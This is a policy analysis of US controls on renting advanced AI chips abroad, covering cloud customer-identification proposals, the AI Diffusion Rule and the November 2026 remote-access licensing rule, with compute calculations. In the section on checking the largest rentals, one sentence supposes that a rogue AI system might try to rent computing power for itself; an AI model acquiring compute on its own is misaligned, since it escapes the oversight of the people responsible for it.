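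The argument for closing the route is that a chip does the same calculations for a customer in Shanghai whether it is in Shanghai or Jakarta. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, The Korea Times reports. Renting even gave Chinese companies access to better chips than they could buy, because the Blackwell chips in the Indonesian and Malaysian cases exceed both of the January 2026 ceilings. Tom's Hardware also notes a concern that companies on the US trade blacklist could rent chips this way.

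Closing the rental gap has drawbacks beyond lost sales. Some customers will turn to smugglers, and others will buy Chinese chips and help China's chip industry grow. A rental ban also removes the cloud provider, the only party outside China that could have seen what the customer was doing. How much these drawbacks matter depends on how good the alternatives to renting are, and Chinese companies' willingness to rent abroad suggests that they found the alternatives worse.

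Leaving rental open makes little sense under a policy of denial, which is meant to limit how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can use. Refusing to sell a company 2,304 chips achieves little if it can rent them for as long as it needs. Supervised rental is better than a ban for safety oversight, because a regulator can learn about large training runs and have a dangerous one stopped. The American rules between 2023 and 2026 served neither aim well, because they allowed Chinese companies to rent the chips but gave no one a clear duty to find out who the renters were or what they were training.

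## Identifying cloud customers and approving data centres

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A year later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, under which officials would approve data-centre operators in advance and limit where they could put their chips. BIS never enforced either scheme, but anyone drafting controls on cloud providers will face most of the same choices.

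### The proposal of January 2024

The identity checks began as a measure against hackers, who can rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators catch up. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. The 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, added requirements to report training runs and duties concerning foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the requirements of both orders in one draft rule.

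Each American provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. The provider would have had to collect every applicant's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, which show where a connection comes from. It would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, using documents or another method it chose, and decide beforehand when to refuse, restrict or close the account of someone it couldn't identify. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify to BIS each year that the programme was up to date.

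A company's name may reveal little about who controls it, so providers would also have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. A provider would have had to verify a foreign investor who owned 30% of an American company, for example. If five foreign investors each owned 20%, none would have met the ownership test, and the provider would have had to judge whether any of them had substantial control. BIS asked the public how to define "substantial control".

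The proposal had no minimum size and covered free trials. This makes sense against hackers, because an attack can come from one cheap server, but for AI oversight it would have collected the names of a huge number of customers who had nothing to do with large models. Providers could have adjusted their checks to the risk, and BIS could have exempted a provider with a good programme for preventing abuse, though that provider would still have had to report training runs.

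American resellers would have counted as providers and had the same duties. BIS couldn't supervise foreign resellers as easily, so their American suppliers would have been responsible for them. A supplier would have been allowed to sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, and would have had to give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that a reseller hadn't fixed a failing programme, the supplier would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

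**Training reports.** A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models by technical conditions, possibly including an amount of compute, and could have updated those conditions without rewriting the rule. The report would have given the customer's identity, the training run's estimated number of operations and expected dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the model's parameters. A foreign reseller would have sent the same report to its supplier, which would have passed it on.

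The duty depended on the provider's knowledge, defined about as broadly as in US export rules. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer, partly with cloud credits, and must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In another, a model becomes reportable partway through training because the plans change. The provider didn't need permission in either case, so the government would have learned of the training run, but the reporting duty wouldn't have stopped it.

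The Commerce Secretary could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts. An order could target a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or a country where a significant number of people did so. Orders would have lapsed after a year unless the Secretary extended them. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, which is slow against hackers who change servers in a day. An order also required malicious cyber activity, so a large training run alone wouldn't have justified one.

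BIS had already asked for comments in 2021 on how to carry out the earlier order, and received 21. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, and some opposed any exemptions, but most thought compliance would be expensive. Some argued that capable hackers would get past identity checks, or that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the US government could bar them from American ones. Others worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law, or said that covering providers' foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the order. BIS left the subsidiaries out, dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers and let each provider design its own checks.

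BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers lost their legal basis. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the government could still have pursued the identity checks.

### Checking only the largest rentals

A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI can exempt nearly all cloud customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks only for customers whose total compute use passes a threshold. It suggests starting at about the training compute of GPT-4, then one of the largest models, and reviewing the threshold regularly.

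Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into operations without looking at the customer's data, though they have to assume a utilisation rate. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a customer would reach the threshold after about 5.6 million H100-hours at full utilisation, or 14 million at 40% utilisation. A rule should specify which rate to assume, or set the limit in chip-hours for each type of chip.

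Egan and Heim propose that the provider issue internal warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the provider hasn't completed its checks before the customer reaches the threshold, it cuts the customer off. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than a frontier developer. An order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, so the provider probably knows the buyer already.

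Because there are so few customers to check, the provider can ask each one for much more information. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, the directors, the beneficial owners' birth dates and home addresses, the purpose of the rental, and any company that will rent the capacity from the customer. The provider would report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, heavy data traffic to a country of concern, or an order far larger than the leading models at the time required. The checks should also confirm that the customer is a real legal entity, since a rogue AI system might try to rent computing power for itself.

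Egan and Heim propose requiring a licence for large cloud rentals to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations subject to special restrictions. They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese companies because it could drive customers to Chinese or other foreign suppliers.

They also suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks on all cloud accounts under the 2021 order and full checks on the largest rentals. This is better than the 2024 proposal, which set one basic standard for all customers and left providers to decide who needed more scrutiny.

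In their 2024 work on cloud oversight, Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers, and identifying customers is only part of these. The table compares the roles with the January 2024 proposal.

| Role | What the provider does | In the January 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and major AI services against theft and attack | No, although training reports had to describe security measures |
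| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of who used how much compute | Partly: identity records and training reports for foreign customers |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of what they report about their systems | Foreign customers' identities only |
| Enforcer | Withholds compute from customers that break the rules | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary ordered it |

Record keeping is the least demanding task for a provider, and it lets investigators trace a model after an incident. Verification would let a regulator compare a developer's reported training compute with the provider's own figures. Enforcement requires a clear legal standard, because a provider can refuse to serve an unlicensed developer only if a government issues licences. Without such a standard, a private company would be deciding which of its customers' models were too dangerous, including models from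 customers that compete with it.

### What one provider can see

A provider knows how much compute a customer has used on its machines but not how much the customer has used elsewhere. In the invented example of a model just below the EU's line, the full count came to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer did the pre-training on one cloud and everything else on another, the first provider would see 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second 1.7 × 10²⁴, so neither would see the customer cross a 10²⁵ threshold. Egan and Heim's 80% warning would still alert the first provider. But if the developer divided the work equally among three clouds, each provider would see about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the 50% warning.

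Splitting up one large training run is inefficient, but it is much easier to separate the stages, for example by generating synthetic data in one place and training on it in another. A customer can also hide its identity by renting through several companies. Egan and Heim expect providers to detect when one customer poses as several on their systems, as many probably already do to enforce their terms of service.

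Someone has to combine the records from different providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but note that US competition law may restrict what competitors can share. They want the authorities to publish guidance, and point out that US agencies have already said companies may share information about cyber threats. A technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

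The simplest solution may be to have providers report to a government office, which would add up the totals. The reporting threshold would then have to be well below the model threshold. With a model threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a reporting threshold of 2 × 10²⁴, a developer would need at least six providers to reach the model threshold without being reported. The lower threshold would cover more customers, but providers could report just a name and a total for most of them and run full checks only on the largest.

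A provider's total can also overstate the compute used to train one model. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a developer's total compute to two to four times that of the final training run. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore rent as much as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Checking the company's identity would do little harm, but a regulator shouldn't treat the rental total as proof that the model has crossed a legal threshold, especially since the EU excludes exploratory research from its count.

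### The comparison with banks

Banks have decades of experience with KYC. American law requires them to identify customers and their beneficial owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim draw two lessons from this history. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Customers also learned to split their money into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. A cloud rule will need penalties large enough to matter to some of the world's richest companies, and a ban on splitting rentals to avoid a threshold.

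The comparison with banks fails in several ways that affect the design of customer checks. When money moves between banks, both banks record the transfer, so investigators can follow it, but a developer that moves from one cloud to another may leave no such trail. A bank also sees the amount and destination of a payment, which are often what make it suspicious, whereas a cloud provider sees heavy use of chips, which looks much the same for a useful model and a dangerous one. Some providers even sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to inspect a customer's data.

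Banks report suspected crimes, such as fraud or drug trafficking, but training a large model is usually legal, so a cloud provider told to report "suspicious" training would have little idea what to look for. A rule for cloud providers is therefore better based on facts, such as the customer's identity and the amount of compute, than on suspicion.

Checking cloud customers is estimated to cost far less than preventing financial crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. BIS put the yearly cost of its 2024 proposal at between about $270,000 and $172 million. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837.

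Small providers would have paid more per customer. On BIS's lower estimates, a provider would spend about $7,900 a year developing, updating and certifying its programme, plus $39 for each new account it checked. That comes to about $820 per account for a provider with ten new accounts a year, and about $47 for one with a thousand. BIS refused to exempt small providers because hackers could use small providers too, but it offered to let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. A scheme for frontier AI avoids most of the problem, since a provider without enough chips to reach the threshold has no customers it needs to check.

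### Whose customers, and in which country

The right ownership test depends on the rule's purpose. The 25% test identifies individual owners, which helps police trace a hacker. Export controls depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a large Chinese company with many small shareholders may have no individual owner above 25%. A provider that followed the 2024 proposal could therefore verify all the required people and still not know whether export rules restricted the customer. A rule meant to deny compute to Chinese companies should require providers to ask who the customer's ultimate parent company is and where it has its headquarters.

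The loss of privacy also depends on the rule's purpose. The 2024 proposal would have had providers collect basic details from every applicant, including Americans, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. Egan and Heim's questions are more intrusive but would apply to only a handful of companies. For AI safety the narrower scheme seems clearly better, because the information is more useful and a breach would expose hundreds of people instead of millions.

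Any national rule gives customers a reason to rent abroad. The 2024 proposal would have made this easy because it excluded foreign subsidiaries, so a customer could have rented from an American company's overseas subsidiary. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might have counted as a foreign reseller, but one with its own machines would probably have escaped the rule. The proposal did not cover providers with no American connection.

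Egan and Heim consider a capacity of more than 10 megawatts enough for a large training run. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have that much, though only a minority held AI chips. They want other governments to adopt the same checks, coordinated by a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The United States could refuse to sell chips to countries or companies that didn't cooperate, though Egan and Heim would have it try diplomacy first.

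### Approving the operator instead

A scheme can also start with the threat to withhold chips. The US government vets a data-centre operator before the operator gets the chips, and approves it only if it meets conditions on security and on how it treats its customers. This works outside the United States because the operator needs American permission to buy the hardware.

In 2024, BIS extended its validated end-user programme to data centres. The programme lets exporters ship to an approved foreign company without a separate licence for each sale. An operator seeking approval had to show officials who its customers were and how it would protect and control access to the chips. Approval let it plan a large site without wondering whether each shipment would get a licence.

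The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 turned accreditation into a worldwide system. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Close partners could generally buy advanced chips freely, embargoed countries such as China effectively couldn't buy them, and all other countries could buy up to a limit. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the top tier had 18 countries and that the rule split the data-centre programme into "universal" and "national" approvals.

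The table shows the main routes for getting chips into the middle tier, with limits converted to H100s at a TPP of 15,832 each.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume allowance | Companies headquartered outside the embargoed countries | 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s |
| Universal approval | Companies headquartered in the United States or a top-tier country | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside them |
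| National approval | Other companies headquartered outside the embargoed countries | A rising limit that reached about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 |
| Ordinary licence | Companies without approval | A shared limit of about 50,000 H100s for each country through 2027 |

American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have needed at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia. As a company grew, it could build more abroad only if it also built more at home or in partner countries.

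The low-volume allowance meant that universities and ordinary businesses did not have to apply for approval, but it was large for an exemption aimed at small buyers. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about 172 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Several companies under common control could also have tried to claim an allowance each, so enforcing the exemption would have required the same ownership checks as a KYC scheme.

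The rule also restricted the export of model weights, or parameters. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. Without it, a company could have trained a model on an approved data centre's chips and sent the weights anywhere. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that the control also restricted cloud services, because the rule presumed that certain services would result in an unauthorised export of controlled weights. Providers therefore effectively couldn't offer those services to customers in China. The presumption did not cover inference or models below the threshold.

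### Why BIS dropped the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two or three days before that, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency said the rule would have burdened industry, "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with countries in the rule's second tier. Mondaq notes that these included Israel, Iceland and much of the European Union. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports considerable opposition from allies and leading American AI companies, although some AI companies had publicly supported the rule.

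The diplomatic objection was strong, but it applied only to the country limits. These capped how many chips companies in friendly countries could buy, and treated Poland and Germany differently although they share a single market. BIS could have removed the limits and kept the approval of data centres and the restriction on training large models for Chinese companies. By abandoning the whole rule, it also gave up its clearest restriction on rented computing, eighteen months before it had a replacement.

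BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until its remote-access rule of November 2026, in which it said that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence about whether worldwide accreditation would have reduced smuggling or Chinese rentals.

In May 2025 BIS replaced it with guidance listing red flags that chip sellers had to investigate before completing a sale. These included a customer that hadn't bought advanced chips before October 2022, a data centre that couldn't show it had the power and cooling to run them, and a cloud company that couldn't confirm that its users weren't headquartered in China.

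Under a separate policy statement on AI training, supplying chips to a cloud provider was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence if the provider would use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS also warned that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that could support such uses.

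The statement did not ban ordinary commercial rentals. If a data centre in Malaysia planned to train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, the chip seller had to look into possible military links, but could go ahead if it had good reason to rule them out. The seller depended on the data centre for this information, and the guidance did not require data centres to verify their customers. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, which closes much of this gap, according to National Law Review.

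## Licensing remote access: the US rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. Its central part, a new § 744.24 of the US export regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power.

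Whoever supplies the hardware or already has it must apply for the licence, not the customer who rents the chips. BIS therefore regulates a service by attaching a condition to the hardware used to provide it. BIS says it is worried that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train or run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Because running a model matters as well as training one, the rule limits how much hardware a company can use rather than the size of a training run.

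### What triggers the licence

Section 744.24 covers the data-centre chips in both of BIS's existing categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, together with servers that contain them and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) lists 24 countries in that group.

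The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, so a German-owned site in Frankfurt with a large Chinese customer needs the same licence as one in Malaysia. WilmerHale notes that American operators get no exception. US export rules normally exempt foreign-made goods, including servers assembled abroad, if only a small share of their content is American, but suppliers can't use that exemption if they know the goods will end up in a restricted data centre.

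**Linked sites.** Operators must add up capacity across linked data centres, which are sites connected by a physical or digital network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. If an operator gives a Chinese company access to 500 H100s in one city and 500 in another and runs them as a single pool, the total is 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit even though each half alone would be under it.

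**Checks on the customer's customers.** BIS expects a chip seller that claims it lacked knowledge to have obtained the data centre's checks on its own customers and to be able to produce them. Never having asked who would use the chips is not a defence. Under a note in the rule, quoted by National Law Review, a data centre's refusal or inability to answer is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller has to resolve that red flag before it ships.

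The checks must also establish whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. That goes further than asking where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese fund that owns 30% of a Singapore company wouldn't usually be its ultimate parent, but the data centre should still find out about the stake. BIS wants this information so that Chinese companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

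According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule's preamble extends the checks to data centre customers that are not themselves restricted but train models for a Chinese company, take part in training them, or merely provide models to one. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 2,000 H100s and sells access to its chatbot to a few hundred businesses, one of which is a Chinese retailer. The preamble's wording seems to allow counting more than the capacity that serves the retailer, though it would make sense to count only that capacity. Either way, the data centre's operator has to know whom the start-up sells to, and its existing contract may not entitle it to that information.

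### Chips that are already in place

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even if the chips don't move. Otherwise, a data centre could avoid the control by buying chips for local customers and taking on a Chinese customer the following month. Whoever has the chips when the use changes must get the licence, including a company that had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use will need BIS's approval, according to National Law Review.

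Data centres that were already serving restricted companies before the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they need to have the licence by then, not just to have applied for it. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but doesn't expressly define the phrase. BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP, since it uses the two interchangeably elsewhere. A data centre that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which would mainly affect its future chip orders.

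### Case-by-case review, with one exception

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, while most direct sales to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. No licence exceptions apply to remote access. The policy newsletter ChinaTalk notes that BIS has published no factors for deciding these cases, so applicants can't tell whether offering monitoring, a limit on training or a promise to exclude military users would help. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year.

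BIS could have used the licences to get the safety information that the abandoned 2024 proposal was meant to provide. For example, it could approve a rental on condition that the data centre reports large training runs and cuts the customer off if asked. Case-by-case review allows such conditions, but the rule doesn't require BIS to impose them.

The exception covers computing power that a restricted company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what each user sees, and BIS doesn't think the systems pose the same threat to national security. A system that generates new text, images, video or software doesn't qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its checks to BIS.

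The exception could be very large. Chris McGuire said on a ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites used by Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from an unnamed company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance according to ChinaTalk. A company like that needs huge numbers of chips for recommendations but could also use them to train a language model, and the data centre's operator would struggle to tell the difference without seeing the customer's code.

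The words "exclusively designed and exclusively used" should exclude chips that handle both recommendations and other work, if BIS enforces them. BIS could ask for an outside auditor to monitor the customer's software as it runs, or require separate clusters for recommendations. Katten also notes that the preamble and the regulation conflict on how long the exception lasts. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence, whereas the regulation exempts them with no time limit. Katten advises companies to check with BIS before relying on the exception.

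### A licence for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and it can add other countries. For example, a Malaysian university now needs a licence even for chips it will use only for its own research.

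Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the country licence if the exporter reports each month on the products, their TPP and everyone involved. The limit on remote access still applies to them. An American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without a country licence, but it needs a licence under § 744.24 if it will rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

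For other applicants, BIS will consider national security, how well the country controls its exports and how far it cooperates on enforcement. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or worse treatment under US export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary of the rule names only the five.

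### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit in § 744.24 converts easily into chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 TPP per B200 ≈ 334 B200s

Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, and a fifth rack puts a customer over the limit. The 32 racks that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model come to 32 million.

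Dividing the limit by 16 gives the rate for 16-bit operations, in trillions a second, whichever chips make up the cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at top speed

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 40% utilisation = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The table shows how long a cluster of that size would take over training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Compute | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
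| Adapting a large existing model (the example from *Thomson*) | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 18 days |
| A run one-tenth the size of the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, pre-training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 months |
| The EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year and 3 weeks |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, pre-training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 years |
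| The threshold in the American state laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 years and 7 months |

Training at 8 bits could halve these times. Even so, training a model to rival the best American ones on a cluster this small would take so long that the model would be out of date when it was finished. A start-up could still train its own respectable model, and a company could adapt a strong open model in under three weeks. The limit looks about right, perhaps a little low, for a rule meant to deny Chinese companies frontier training.

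The limit is low enough to affect ordinary business. If a company runs a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and its chips reach only 10% of their top speed because inference often uses them less efficiently than training does, a cluster at the limit would produce about 375,000 tokens a second. That is about 16 million 2,000-token answers a day, which would be plenty for a bank's customer service but far too little for a national chatbot. A large Chinese airline or car maker could exceed the limit without training any models.

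The AI Diffusion Rule let a company buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. BIS can defend the lower limit because it applies to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule's allowance was open only to companies headquartered elsewhere. The new limit will also allow more capable training runs as methods improve, even if BIS doesn't change it. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, in two years a cluster at the limit will do in a year what would take about 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. BIS hasn't set a date to review the limit, so the limit has the same weakness as the fixed compute thresholds for models.

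### Capacity, time and separate sites

The limit is on the rate of computation, and its wording sets no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one week far exceeds it, although at 40% utilisation the chips perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company that rents 700 H100s for a year does not trigger the rule, although at the same utilisation its chips perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much.

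A limit on chip-hours would treat those two customers more sensibly. But a data centre's operator knows in advance how many chips a contract provides, and may not know how long the customer will stay. A rate limit also suits the aim of stopping frontier training, because developers want results in months. BIS could combine the two by exempting short rentals below a set number of chip-hours, which would help companies that need many chips for a brief test.

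Splitting the rental between sites is a more serious problem. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Its 7,000 chips total 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit, yet no operator supplies more than 11.1 million. The company would struggle to train one large model on such scattered chips, but it could divide the work of answering users' requests much more easily, since each site can run its own copy of the model.

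BIS might reply that the sites become linked once the customer spreads its work across them over the internet, because the definition includes digital links. That reading would cover the scheme, but each operator would have to know about the other nine. As with the customer checks that BIS proposed in 2024, someone would need to combine the providers' records, and § 744.24 doesn't assign that job to anyone.

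Operators also can't be sure how to count chips rented by several customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site, the total is 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, though none of the three comes near the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add them together. The text refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests that it must. Adding them together would also make shell companies less useful, since a customer couldn't stay below the limit by renting under three names. But a small firm's request for 50 chips could then put a whole site over the limit.

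Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how totals are added up. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest. Separation would make the count easier to check but would also let an operator argue that its sites are no longer linked.

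### How much the rule could slow China down

The most detailed public estimate of the rule's effect comes from ChinaTalk, which modeled China's supply of AI computing power. It estimates that rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of the total in November 2026. In April it had put the share at more than a third using a different model, so the figure is still sensitive to assumptions.

The share rises to a third for what ChinaTalk calls frontier-usable compute, meaning chips in clusters of more than 2,000. It rises because Chinese companies rent chips in larger clusters than they can usually build with domestic chips. By this estimate, the rented clusters were equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. That is nearly 1,600 times the limit in § 744.24 and roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

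Two other pieces of evidence suggest that rented chips matter. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers couldn't lawfully buy Blackwell chips, so they must have rented or smuggled any they used. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants added capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

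ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a delay, meaning how much later China's frontier-usable compute reaches a given level than it would without the rule. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, the model gives a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028. This share depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through anyway. Uncertainty about the share accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

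The rows below use invented inputs to show how much those choices matter. Each assumes that the delay grows in proportion to the share stopped.

| Case | Covered by the rule | Licensed by BIS | Leaks through anyway | Share stopped | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 20% | 68% | 7 months |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 30% | 39% | 4 months |
| Loose | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 6 to 7 weeks |

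In ChinaTalk's view, the rule's legal scope covers nearly all the visible rented compute, which fits the first row of the table. A broad exception for recommender systems would move the result towards the last row.

A rough check suggests that the model's scale is reasonable. If China lost a third of its frontier-usable compute, it would need to grow its remaining stock by half to recover, which would take about seven months if the stock doubled every year. ChinaTalk's figure implies a delay of a little over ten months if the rule stopped all rentals. The longer delay would fit slower growth, or a rising share of rented chips by 2028. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had expected overseas leasing by the big Chinese cloud companies to double by 2029.

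ChinaTalk expects a narrower gap between American and Chinese models than between the two countries' chips, because Chinese developers can copy proven methods, train on the outputs of American models or steal their parameters. They would still need chips to offer the resulting models to many users, so the rule would limit that too. The model used to estimate the delay in compute leaves out Chinese companies' use of data centres in the United States, which could undo much of that delay.

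### Renting in Virginia

A Chinese company that can no longer rent 10,000 chips in Johor may be able to rent them in Virginia. According to National Law Review, § 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. BIS never adopted its proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, so an American provider doesn't have to collect the customer details that BIS expects from a Malaysian one.

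US data centres would have plenty of room for Chinese companies' overseas leasing, which SemiAnalysis forecast at nearly 4 gigawatts in 2029. That is about 7% of the 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that ChinaTalk expects the United States to have by the end of 2026. Much of that capacity already has tenants, though, and the owners might not want the political trouble. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

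There is some reason to leave out computing rented inside the United States. American police can get a warrant for a building in Virginia, and the government can order an American company to keep records or cut off a customer far more easily than it can a foreign one. Domestic rental would also give the government the supervision and leverage that defenders of open rental have always promised, but only if providers have to identify their customers and report that information. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the position. A clarification might not be enough, because § 744.24 depends on a shipment or a transfer abroad. Identity checks under the 2021 executive order would be a better place to start.

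### Was renting already illegal?

In the rule's preamble, BIS says that some large rentals that companies thought had been lawful since 2023 already required a licence. Its headquarters test requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters. BIS says this included chips in any data centre where a restricted company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. Holland & Knight quote the preamble as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that such a company receives. BIS advises companies that broke this control to report themselves.

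This older control depends on the share of a data centre that a Chinese company uses, while § 744.24 depends on the amount, so they apply to different customers.

| Data centre | Chips used by a Chinese company | Over the 12 million TPP limit? | Over 50% of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (9.5 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 (63 million TPP) | Yes | No |
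| 2,304 B200s | 2,304 (83 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

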